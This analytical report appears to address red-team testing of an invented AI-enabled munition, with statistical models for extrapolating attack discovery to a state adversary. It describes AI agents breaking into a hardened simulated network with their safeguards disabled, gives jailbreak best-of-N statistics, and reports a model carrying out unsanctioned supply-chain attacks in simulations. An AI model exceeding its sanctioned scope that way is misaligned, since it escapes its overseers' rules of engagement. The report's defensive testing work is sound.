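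The team could then pass its best coverings to the testers who play the enemy in the operational test. At least one team member should join those testers, because someone there has to know each covering's limits, for example that it works only from the left or only before noon.

At an assumed $8,000 per person-week, the extra 92 person-weeks would cost about $740,000, less than half a percent of the munition's development budget. Finding the people would be harder because red-team operators are in short supply. In the extra 23 weeks, the same four testers could instead test seven other weapons for three weeks each.

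The contractor may also retrain the recogniser during testing, and doing so in week 10, for example, may waste some of the team's earlier work. The testers could ask the contractor to freeze one version for them, or they could check how many of their coverings still work on the retrained version.

Half a year is only a sixth of the laboratory's three years, and more time doesn't make a team more inventive. If the four testers run out of ideas in week eight, the remaining weeks will improve the ratio but not the test. The log should therefore record when the team made each discovery as well as how many hours it worked.

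### Automating the red team

AI agents can now do much of a network red team's work. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, without human help, broke into the hardest simulated company network the UK government's testers had built. The network, Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive research. Its builders followed many standard defensive practices and left no deliberate way in.

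Zorz (2026) explained in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models started on a machine that was connected to the network but had no passwords for it. Their only instruction was to recover the scrambled form of one administrator's password. To do this, they formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
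|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute had spent five months building the network. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking. The network had automatic protection but no defenders watching it, and its builders had turned off one set of Windows defences for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models pretend to be inside the network from the start, which in effect gave them a white card by accident. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the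 next version will have separate tests for attacks starting outside and inside the network, much as the munition's testers separate their two tiers.

The munition's launch tablet and the contractor's training servers are fairly similar targets to Zero Energy, and the Army could reasonably set agents on copies of both. The recogniser is a different kind of target. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break published defences against adversarial examples on their own. One agent broke 75 percent of the defences written as tidy, exercise-like code, but only 13 percent of those in researchers' original code. A stronger model broke 21 percent of the originals. Models have improved enormously since early 2025, so today's agents would probably do much better. But these attacks were entirely digital and didn't have to work on a physical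 object such as a tank.

Automation will save less time on the munition than on a network for the same reason. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to do a reverse-engineering task that might take an expert about 12 hours, making it roughly 70 times as fast. If agents sped up all of the red team's computer work that much, and that work was half the job, the team would still finish only about twice as fast, because printing, fitting and flying the coverings would take as long as before.

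Agents might also find patterns that exploit a quirk of the software copy and don't work through a real lens. The testers should check a sample through the munition's own camera before they pay to print anything.

The Pentagon has been moving in this direction since at least fiscal 2023, when DOT&E started a project to buy tools that automate red teams' existing tasks, possibly with AI to help plan and run assessments. DOT&E also arranged a permanent test range for attacks on AI systems and was working to obtain models under development for red teams to practise on.

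The Army would first need a suitable model. According to Thesis9, OpenAI offers the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 only to approved security users. A red team also can't send a classified recogniser to a commercial server, so it would need to run an agent on its own secure computers. The agents would also have to obey the rules of engagement. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. If the rules for testing the munition put the contractor's live servers off limits, the testers should make sure the agents have no connection to those servers rather than rely on telling the agents to avoid them.

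A foreign state can use agents too, including ones that anyone can download and run without a company's permission. NIST tested Kimi K3, a downloadable Chinese model, on one of the British institute's easier networks, and it succeeded in one of ten attempts. On that network, the best downloadable models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. A full-length attempt cost about $85 with a Claude Opus model and $1.19 with the downloadable DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheaper model isn't necessarily as good.

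If agents make both sides ten times as productive, the laboratory does the equivalent of 60,000 person-weeks, the red team does 120, and the ratio is still 500. The ratio could also grow, because agents run on computing power and the laboratory has far more of it.

But computing is easier to buy than experienced testers. The red team's 8 processors provide 24 processor-weeks over three weeks, compared with the laboratory's 30,000. If the Army rented 1,000 processors for three weeks, it would have 3,000 processor-weeks, and the ratio for computing would fall to 10. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, this would cost about $1 million. The enemy could also rent more processors, but the Army would at least have tried the attacks that a moderately well-equipped laboratory would find by computer search.

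Automated search still can't find some attacks for the Army. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, Elite, though the best human attackers may be able to. The munition's red team still needs those attackers, as well as the camouflage sergeant.

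### Testing again after fielding

A test result goes out of date when the recogniser or the enemy changes, or when attackers get better tools. DOT&E's *FY 2024 Annual Report* (2025) calls for testing to continue after fielding, particularly for systems with AI, because they will keep changing. DOT&E also expects the side that fixes its software fastest to have the advantage in a future war, and wants testers to measure that ability deliberately.

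For the munition, the Army could time how long it takes, after getting a sample of a new enemy covering, to retrain the recogniser and load it onto the soldiers' munitions. If that takes five weeks, every new covering gives the enemy at least five weeks of protection. A red team can run this test in peacetime by producing a covering that the contractor hasn't seen.

Retraining can also undo some of the enemy's work. C4ISRNET's *Pentagon's weapon tester pushes for better assessments of offensive cyber tools* (2021) quotes General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, as saying in 2019 that the command's cyber capabilities "rarely last six months," since an adversary can patch the flaws they depend on at any moment. Retraining a recogniser is a less reliable patch, because old patterns may still fool the new version. The Army will know how much protection it has gained only if somebody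 attacks that version.

Attackers' tools are improving fast enough to make an old red-team result misleading even if the munition and the enemy's forces stay the same. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level hacking tasks set by Britain's AI Security Institute. A year later, the institute assessed Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded at 73 percent of them. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could do reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace, the length would grow about 34-fold in the two years between scheduled updates of a threat module. Planners shouldn't expect the trend to continue for a decade, but a red-team result from 2031 could look weak by 2033.

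The table gives possible retest triggers for the invented munition. One of them is its critical intelligence parameter. The person-weeks are assumptions.

| Trigger | Who should notice | What the testers do | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contractor retrains the recogniser | Program office | Try all the stored coverings, then design new ones against the new version before its release | 4 |
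| A new VOLT report or threat module changes the adversary profile | The program's intelligence analyst | Test the entries that have changed | 6 |
| The enemy recovers five intact munitions | Intelligence center | Repeat the laboratory campaign with more time | 104 |
| An enemy brigade has a covering that lowers recognition below 60 percent, the critical intelligence parameter | Intelligence center | Fly against a sample, or the best available copy, within 30 days | 8 |
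| Someone steals the parameters or training pictures | The contractor or counterintelligence staff | Tell commanders that the second-tier result now applies, then attack the replacement recogniser | 12 |
| A year passes without a fresh attack | Operational test agency | Attack the current version with the latest AI agents | 12 |

Testing the new version against the old coverings takes little work, especially if the testers have kept good pictures of them. But the contractor may have trained the new version on those pictures, so the testers also need to try a new attack.

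A contractor who sends out small updates every week would trigger the first row about 50 times a year and use up 200 person-weeks. The Army could instead use software to test the stored coverings against every update, and call in the red team once a quarter or when recognition of any vehicle changes by more than three percentage points. But an update could still create a new blind spot without changing any of the scores.

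According to the table, a quiet year with two retrainings, one revised threat module and the annual attack requires 26 person-weeks. Over ten years that comes to 260, more than twenty times the effort of the original test. Adding all of this to the red team's side of the effort ratio would be wrong, because an attack on the 2031 recogniser is only partial evidence about the 2036 one. The laboratory's work also loses value as the recogniser changes, but the laboratory can keep its best patterns and try them on each version it captures.

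Most of the triggers depend on noticing something the enemy wants to hide. If the enemy keeps its coverings in storage, the intelligence center may see nothing, and the first to find out will be soldiers whose munitions fly past the tanks. Those soldiers could send back video and scraps of cloth, and a red team could start work on copies the same week. The Army would have to name and fund that team beforehand, because its members would otherwise be busy testing something else.

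## Extrapolating from the test to a sustained state effort

Suppose the munition's red team finishes its 12 person-weeks without finding a covering that beats the recogniser. The general deciding whether to buy the munition wants to know whether a state laboratory with 6,000 person-weeks would fail too. The test result alone isn't enough to tell, because the answer depends mostly on how discoveries build up with effort, and three weeks without a discovery reveal little about that. But the testers can work out how much each assumption affects the answer, compare the assumptions with data from other fields, and give the general a range of estimates.

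### Finding an attack and using it

The testers should distinguish the chance that the laboratory finds a working covering from how often that covering would hide a tank in battle. For this munition, a covering "works" if it lowers the recognition rate below 60 percent, the threshold in the critical intelligence parameter.

Researchers who study jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model to give answers its developers trained it to refuse) face the same choice. They usually count an attack as successful if at least one of many attempts works. *The Great Pretender* (2026) measures reliability instead, counting an attack as successful only if every attempt works.

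"At least once" is the right count for the laboratory's search, because the laboratory needs to succeed only once in three years, but a tank crew needs the covering to work every time a munition flies over. If a munition recognises a covered tank on 35 percent of passes, and three munitions pass over with independent results, the tank escapes all three 27 percent of the time (0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65). But the three carry the same recogniser, and a covering that defeats one approaching from the north will probably defeat the next from the north. If all three always gave the same result, the tank would escape 65 percent of the time. The true figure is probably between 27 and 65 percent.

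Testers can measure reliability more precisely by flying more passes. If the munition recognises the tank on 7 of 20 passes, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 18 to 57 percent. With 21 of 60 passes, the range narrows to 24 to 48 percent. But testers can't learn from more passes whether the laboratory would have found that covering.

Averaging the two numbers would mislead the general. If the laboratory has an even chance of finding a covering that cuts recognition from 85 percent to 35, the average is 60 percent, but recognition in a war would be either the promised 85 percent or 35 percent across the whole stockpile.

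### A constant rate of discovery

The simplest assumption is that every person-week has the same small chance of producing a working covering, whoever does the work and whatever came before. If λ is the average number of finds per person-week, the chance of finding nothing in E person-weeks is:

e^(−λE)

The red team found nothing in 12 person-weeks. To get the highest rate that fits this result reasonably well, testers set the chance of finding nothing to 5 percent and solve for the rate λ, which gives ln(20)/12, or about 0.25 finds per person-week. This is a 95 percent upper bound, because at any higher rate the red team would have found something more than 95 percent of the time.

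At 0.25 finds per person-week, the laboratory would find about 1,500 working coverings. But the true rate could also be zero, and the laboratory would then find none. The test therefore can't provide a useful estimate of how many the laboratory would find.

The test result is still useful for judging a weaker enemy. A tank crew of four who spend a day on the problem put in 0.8 of a person-week. If they are no better than the red team, the same bound gives them at most an 18 percent chance of finding a working covering. But an army with a hundred crews would put in 80 person-weeks in a day, and a crew that found a working covering would tell the others.

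The Army could ask how much testing would be enough. To show with 95 percent confidence that the laboratory's chance is below p, the red team has to find nothing after spending this many times the laboratory's effort:

ln(20) / (−ln(1 − p))

To show that the laboratory's chance was below 10 percent, a red team would have to put in 28.4 times the laboratory's effort, or about 170,000 person-weeks, and find nothing. To show that it was below 50 percent, the red team would need 4.3 times the effort, or about 26,000 person-weeks. A red team that matched the laboratory's 6,000 person-weeks and found nothing could show only that the chance was below 95 percent.

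A Bayesian calculation gives a single probability instead of a bound. Testers describe what they believed about λ before the test (the prior) and update it with the result. A gamma distribution is convenient for this, and one with a shape of 0.5 and a negligible rate is a common way to express knowing very little. If the red team finds nothing in R person-weeks, the chance that the laboratory finds nothing in S person-weeks is then:

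(R / (R + S))^0.5

With R = 12 and S = 6,000, the weapon has a 4.5 percent chance of surviving the laboratory's campaign. The table shows both calculations for larger red-team efforts.

| Red team's person-weeks without a find | Upper bound on the laboratory's chance (95% confidence) | Chance that the weapon survives (Bayesian) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Nearly 100% | 4.5% |
| 104 | Nearly 100% | 13% |
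| 600 | Nearly 100% | 30% |
| 6,000 | 95% | 71% |
| 26,000 | 50% | 90% |
| 170,000 | 10% | 98% |

The 4.5 percent figure comes largely from the prior, though a general could easily mistake it for a measurement. The exponent in the formula is the prior's shape. A tester who thinks most recognisers have very few weaknesses might choose a shape of 0.1, which would raise the weapon's chance of surviving to 54 percent. A shape of 1 would lower it to 0.2 percent.

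The result also depends on the unit of effort. The red team tried two full-size coverings, and the laboratory would try 300. If effort is counted in coverings instead of person-weeks, the 0.5 prior gives the weapon an 8 percent chance of withstanding all 300. Testers who report a Bayesian figure should state the prior and show the result for at least one other prior.

### When the rate changes

Attackers seldom make discoveries at a constant rate. A simple model can allow for this by making the expected number of finds proportional to effort raised to the power k. The rate of discovery is constant if k is 1, falls over time if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The table shows the effect of a 500-fold effort in each case, again assuming the 0.5 prior and a red team that found nothing.

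| k | Expected finds multiply by | Chance that the weapon survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.7 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 22 | 21% |
| 1 | 500 | 4.5% |
| 1.5 | About 11,000 | 0.9% |

A low k is plausible if the recogniser has a few obvious weaknesses and little else to exploit. The red team tries stripes, nets and false outlines in its first weeks, and its later ideas are mostly variations on them. Forty people who have read the same papers may also duplicate each other's work.

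A high k is plausible if the laboratory learns as it goes. In its first year it might get the cameras working, train its own copy of the recogniser and build an outdoor test site without finding a working covering. It would then search much faster in its second year. Better AI tools would also raise k.

Attacks that need several discoveries also raise k. Suppose a covering works only if the laboratory knows both how the camera adjusts to poor light and which parts of a tank the recogniser relies on. If the laboratory makes each discovery at a slow, steady rate, the chance of having made both grows at first with the square of its effort. A three-week test would almost certainly find no working covering, and the result would look the same as for a strong recogniser.

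Researchers have measured a rising rate in software testing. Fuzzing is automated testing that feeds a program huge numbers of partly random inputs to see what breaks, and many fuzzers use what they learn from earlier inputs to choose new ones. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) point out that this increases the chance of discovering a specific error as a campaign goes on. An estimate that ignores the increase will make the program look safer than it is.

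Results also depend on how a team organises its work. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* reports evidence that teams find more flaws when they work breadth-first, looking briefly at many possible targets before studying any of them deeply. A laboratory with three years has time to discover which way of working suits it, but a red team with three weeks has to choose one without comparing them first.

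Estimating k from the timing of the red team's finds would take far more finds than a short test produces. Suppose the team had found three working coverings, after 2, 5 and 11 person-weeks of a 12-person-week test. The best estimate of k is the number of finds divided by the sum of ln(12/t), where t is the effort at each find. That gives 3/2.75, or about 1.1, but the 95 percent range runs from 0.22 to 2.6. A 500-fold effort would then multiply the finds by anywhere from a factor of 4 to a factor of 12 million.

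### Estimating what the red team has missed

A red team that has not produced a working covering will usually have found smaller weaknesses. Testers can use the log of when each one was found to plot the number of different weaknesses against effort. If this discovery curve is still climbing steeply when the test ends, the team stopped too early. If it has flattened, there may be little left for that team to find.

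The Good–Turing estimate gives the rough chance that the team's next attempt will reveal a new kind of weakness. It is the number of kinds the team has seen exactly once, divided by the number of attempts. The team came close to missing any kind it saw only once, so many such kinds suggest that it missed others. According to *STADS* (2018), which applies the method to security testing, Alan Turing developed it while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War.

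Suppose the red team shows 200 patterns to its software copy of the recogniser, and 59 of them make it miss some tanks. The testers sort these 59 by what seems to have confused the recogniser.

| Kind of weakness | Patterns that exploited it |
|---|---|
| Stripes across the turret | 31 |
| Hidden wheels | 14 |
| Broken outline of the gun | 6 |
| False shadow under the hull | 2 |
| Shiny patches | 2 |
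| Four other kinds | 1 each |

Four kinds appear once, so the estimated chance that the next pattern reveals a new kind is 4/200, or 2 percent. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, gives formulas for predicting what further testing would find. A rough estimate of the number of kinds still unseen is the square of the number seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice. Here that is 16/4, or four. Another 200 patterns should reveal about 2.5 of them, after which the chance that the next pattern reveals a new kind would be 0.7 percent.

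Such forecasts work well only when they extrapolate a short way beyond the data. In the early 1940s, the naturalist Corbet had spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya, and he asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would catch in another two. Corbet had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. Good and Toulmin later improved on Fisher's answer with a simple formula that alternately adds and subtracts these counts (118 − 74 + 44 − 24 and so on) and predicts 75 new species.

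*The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) proves that when the second sample is no larger than the first, the formula's worst-case error is within a factor of two of the best possible. Beyond that size, its errors grow quickly. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, constructed better formulas and proved that no method can reliably extrapolate to a second sample that is larger than the first by more than a factor proportional to the logarithm of the first sample's size.

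For 200 patterns, the natural logarithm is about 5. For the red team's 15 million pictures, it is about 17, far short of 500. The exact limit depends on how much error the testers will accept, but as a rough guide, the number of pictures needed to extrapolate by a factor of 500 would have more than 200 digits.

The Good–Turing estimate can also mislead when discoveries come in bunches. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe a program with a part that tests rarely reach. After 99 runs, the tests had covered four pieces of code exactly once, which gave an estimate of 0.04. The hundredth run entered the rare part and covered about a thousand new pieces at once, so the estimate jumped to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain something seen only once, which gives 3 out of 100. In tests on real programs,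 their estimate's median error was a fifth of the Good–Turing estimate's. The munition's testers should likewise count a pattern once, even if it reveals several weaknesses.

A bigger problem is that these methods assume the next attempts will be like the earlier ones. Corbet could use his table to estimate how many more butterflies his traps would catch, but not to learn anything about moths that fly at night. If the red team used only printed patterns, a flat discovery curve is no evidence about heated panels or sheet metal. Böhme adds that the guarantees cover only the kinds of failure the testing tools can detect.

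### Students breaking into a computer system

Experiments with people give some support to the assumption of a constant rate. In *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) used data from intrusion experiments to divide an attack into three phases. In one experiment, undergraduates attacked a distributed computer system while researchers continuously recorded their actions (*Security intrusion process*, 1997).

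Attackers in the learning phase rarely succeed, and then mostly by luck. In the standard phase they apply known methods and succeed much more often. In the innovative phase they have used up the known methods and must invent new ones, so success becomes rare again. The times between break-ins in the standard phase followed an exponential distribution, as they would if break-ins occurred at a constant rate.

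The constant rate therefore applied only to the middle of the attack. A red team that spends its three weeks learning how the recogniser works will find nothing, and a forecast based on that result would greatly overstate the munition's resistance to attack. A team that starts with a set of published patterns may be in the standard phase from the second day. If it finds several weaknesses, a forecast that assumes the same rate would probably overstate how many the laboratory finds in its third year.

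The three phases probably transfer to weapons better than any rate would, because the students were attacking a computer system in the 1990s and could try again within minutes. Weapon testers can apply the phases by marking in their own log when the team stopped learning and when it ran out of known methods. If it never ran out, the test provides no evidence about the innovative phase, where a state laboratory might spend most of its time.

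### How often two groups find the same flaw

A red team's finds are more reassuring if an enemy would have found the same ones, because the contractor can then fix them first. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, measured something close to this for software. A private group of exploit developers, which they call BUSBY, gave them data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. (A zero-day is a flaw for which no public fix exists, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw.)

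The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before somebody else publicly revealed the flaw. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter more than 9.5 years. A model with a constant yearly risk of discovery fitted the data best. Outsiders found and disclosed 5.76 percent of the flaws in the stockpile in a typical year, and about 40 percent over the full 14 years.

The yearly figure of 5.76 percent is less precise than it looks. If the risk of discovery is constant, an average life of 6.9 years implies that outsiders find about 13.5 percent a year, more than twice as many. Ablon and Bogart calculated the average life by fitting a curve to data on 127 exploits, but took the 5.76 percent from the median of yearly counts that included other exploits. RAND, the research organisation that published the study, later reported average lives of about three years for flaws in two kinds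 of IT infrastructure software.

If the same rates applied to the munition, outsiders would find between 16 and 35 percent of the red team's weaknesses within three years. The laboratory's best covering would then most likely exploit a weakness the red team never found. But Ablon and Bogart could count only public discoveries, so a foreign agency that had found the same flaws and kept quiet wouldn't appear in their data.

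Findings from software also transfer poorly to weapons for other reasons. Thousands of people search popular software for flaws, while perhaps one laboratory would study the munition. Software also has millions of lines of code that can contain different flaws. A recogniser may have fewer kinds of weakness, which would make two groups more likely to find the same one.

The Army could measure the overlap directly with two independent red teams. Suppose one finds six weaknesses, the other finds five, and two are on both lists. If all weaknesses are equally easy to find, a rough estimate of the total is 6 × 5 / 2, or 15. Together the teams have found nine different weaknesses, so about six remain. If both teams tend to find the easy ones first, the total is probably higher.

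The study also gives a reason not to assume that a rate will stay constant. Starting in 2008, some of BUSBY's new exploits lasted longer than its earlier ones. Ablon and Bogart couldn't tell why, but suggested that a new technique or even one new employee might explain it. A state laboratory could change in the same way without outsiders noticing.

BUSBY's staff needed a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, not counting the time spent finding the flaw. If the laboratory needed a similar time to turn a weakness into a first usable covering, that step would take up very little of its three years.

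### The cost of finding one more flaw

*Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) provides the best evidence for a falling rate of discovery. In more than four years' worth of computing time spent fuzzing almost 300 programs, the number of new flaws grew only with the logarithm of effort, so each doubling of the number of machines added about the same number of new flaws. Twice as many machines can, however, find the same flaws again in half the time.

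They illustrate this with a company that has stopped finding flaws by fuzzing with 25,000 machines. It moves to 2.5 million machines, finds five more critical flaws in a month, and fixes them. An attacker with 250 million machines and the same fuzzer would then find at most about five others.

A 500-fold increase in effort is about nine doublings. If the munition's red team found one new weakness between its sixth and twelfth person-week, the laboratory would find about nine more under the logarithmic rule, compared with about 1,000 at a constant rate. The laboratory would probably find any weakness the red team had found very soon, since 40 people do 12 person-weeks of work in a day and a half.

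The rule has limits even for software. Böhme and Falk rescaled the times of events in ordinary campaigns instead of running millions of machines, and they assumed that machines share what they learn instantly. One program, LibXML2, behaved unexpectedly. When they continued its campaigns for three months, discovery sped up partway through and then followed a new straight line. A red team that stopped at the end of the slow stretch would have concluded that little was left to find.

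A more important objection for weapons, raised by practitioners who read the results, is that Böhme and Falk held the fuzzer constant, while a better one can cut the work needed to find a flaw by orders of magnitude. A laboratory with three years will surely improve its methods. The logarithmic rule may describe the red team's computer search for patterns fairly well if nobody changes the software, but it probably underestimates what forty inventive people would find.

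### Repeated attacks on language models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 come closer to AI-enabled weapons because they measure attacks on machine-learning models. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 jailbreak attempts on each of 159 harmful requests to predict the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, the predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average.

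A simpler method, which assumed that any request that had not succeeded in 100 attempts would never succeed, missed by 12.04 points. A commander short of time might read the munition's test the same way. The simpler method's estimates were too low in 11 of the 12 cases and exact in the other. The better method's estimates were also usually a little low, and its largest error, about six points, was an underestimate.

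Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of two attacks can reverse as attempts increase. Against one model, an attack that did worse than another on the first attempt was doing better by the fifteenth. An army that compares two munitions after three weeks of testing could likewise choose the one that would do worse over three years.

A forecast that works for a set of requests might fail for one weapon. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that when attempts on a single target have a fixed chance of success, the chance that they all fail shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The slower power-law improvement appears only in the average over many targets, because a few very difficult ones keep the average failure rate high. The Army is buying one recogniser, and the red team can't tell from a string of failures whether that recogniser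 is one of the difficult targets.

Researchers still disagree about the shape of the curve. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that success does not follow a clean power law, and says the limited size of the datasets explains why growth appears to become exponential at high numbers of attempts. If the shape is uncertain even for attacks that researchers can repeat thousands of times, testers shouldn't rely heavily on any one value of k for a munition.

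Researchers have also forecast failures they hadn't yet seen. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) does this from the most extreme results in a small sample. When the curve fitted to those results was moderately low for the worst cases, the forecasts severely underestimated how often bad behaviour would occur. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses 30 percent of a set of 7,725 queries to model the risk in the other 70 percent.

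These results are encouraging for short forecasts, but the munition's testers need to extrapolate by a factor of 500, against an enemy who will change methods. Feng and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of 10, and the study of tail risks by a little over two, both with the same kinds of attack throughout. Feng and colleagues also warn that their fitted values apply to one set of requests and one attack method and may not hold for others.

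The jailbreak results transfer best to the most similar part of the red team's work, which is showing the software copy large numbers of computer-made patterns. They transfer poorly to full-size coverings, because the laboratory would spend days on each one and use what it learned to design the next, whereas a jailbreak attempt takes almost no effort and doesn't depend on the one before.

### Asking experts

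No dataset covers the munition, so somebody has to choose the prior and the value of k. People often make such choices informally. Representatives of a company whose fuzzer helps certify the security of medical devices told Böhme and a colleague that individual researchers decide when to stop testing, mostly from experience. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough.

Structured expert judgement is a more careful way to extrapolate from the test. The organisers question experts separately, before any discussion, and ask for a range as well as a best guess. They also ask questions whose answers they know but the experts don't. The version developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke gives more weight to experts who do well on these questions.

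Suppose one expert thinks the laboratory has a 60 percent chance of finding a working covering within three years, and another says 95 percent. The plain average of their estimates is 77.5 percent. If the first expert did much better on the test questions and gets 80 percent of the weight, the weighted average is 67 percent. The test questions for the munition could come from earlier red-team campaigns, for example, how many recognisers had failed after 100 person-weeks of attack.

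The method has a fairly good record in other fields. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies that used it. Weighting experts by performance beat a plain average in 26 of them, judged on test questions that had not been used to set the weights. This shows that weighting usually helps, but a group of experts can still all be wrong, particularly if they learned from the same published attacks.

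The zero-day study provides one useful comparison between expert estimates and measured results in security. In 2015, before they had BUSBY's data, RAND researchers roughly estimated that two parties would find the same flaw within a year about 10 percent of the time. Ablon and Bogart then measured 5.76 percent. The estimate was too high by less than a factor of two, which is good for a rough guess, and it was below the 13.5 percent implied by the flaws' average life. But this is a single comparison, and the experts were estimating something that happens every year, whereas nobody gets regular feedback on whether foreign laboratories have beaten American recognisers.

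Experts will probably be more useful on narrow questions than on the final probability. A camouflage specialist can judge how many different coverings a tank crew would tolerate, and a machine-learning researcher can judge whether a copied recogniser would be close enough to the original to practise on. The organisers should question the experts before they hear the red team's result. Otherwise, a clean result could influence them more than 12 person-weeks of testing justifies.

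### A paragraph for the decision-maker

The testers can now combine their estimates. Suppose that in a second tier of testing, with the recogniser's parameters, the red team did find a covering that cut recognition to 35 percent. The laboratory could get a similar covering by obtaining the parameters, or by finding one without them. If q is the chance of the first and x is the chance of the second when it doesn't have the parameters, its total chance is:

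q + (1 − q)x

This assumes that the parameters would be enough for the laboratory to succeed, as they were for the red team. The earlier example put q between 23 and 60 percent. Assumptions that favour the munition (q of 23 percent, a prior with a shape of 0.1 and k of 0.5) give an x of 27 percent and a total of 44 percent. Assumptions that favour the laboratory (q of 60 percent, a shape of 0.5 and k of 1.5) give a total of over 99 percent.

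Even a range this wide can help the general, because its favourable end is close to an even chance. The Army should buy the munition only if it would still be worth having after the enemy issues such a covering, at least until the contractor can retrain the recogniser. An invented paragraph for the general might read:

Intelligence reports indicate that the adversary sends recovered munitions to a state laboratory, but not how many people work there. The test team assumed 40 specialists working for three years, or 6,000 person-weeks. Four testers spent 12 person-weeks attacking a copy of the recogniser that they could query but not open, and found no covering that lowered recognition below 60 percent. With the recogniser's parameters, they found one in another four person-weeks. The munition recognised a tank with this covering on 21 of 60 passes, or 35 percent (95 percent range: 24 to 48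 percent). The team did not test smoke. It puts the chance that the laboratory will have a similar covering within three years at between about 45 and 99 percent. For the low figure, the team assumed that such coverings are rare, that discoveries slow down as the work goes on, and that the parameters are hard to obtain; for the high figure, it assumed the opposite. Confidence in this range is low because the range depends more on these assumptions than on the test. If testers find a similar covering without the parameters in a longer campaign, the Army should assume that the laboratory can find one too.
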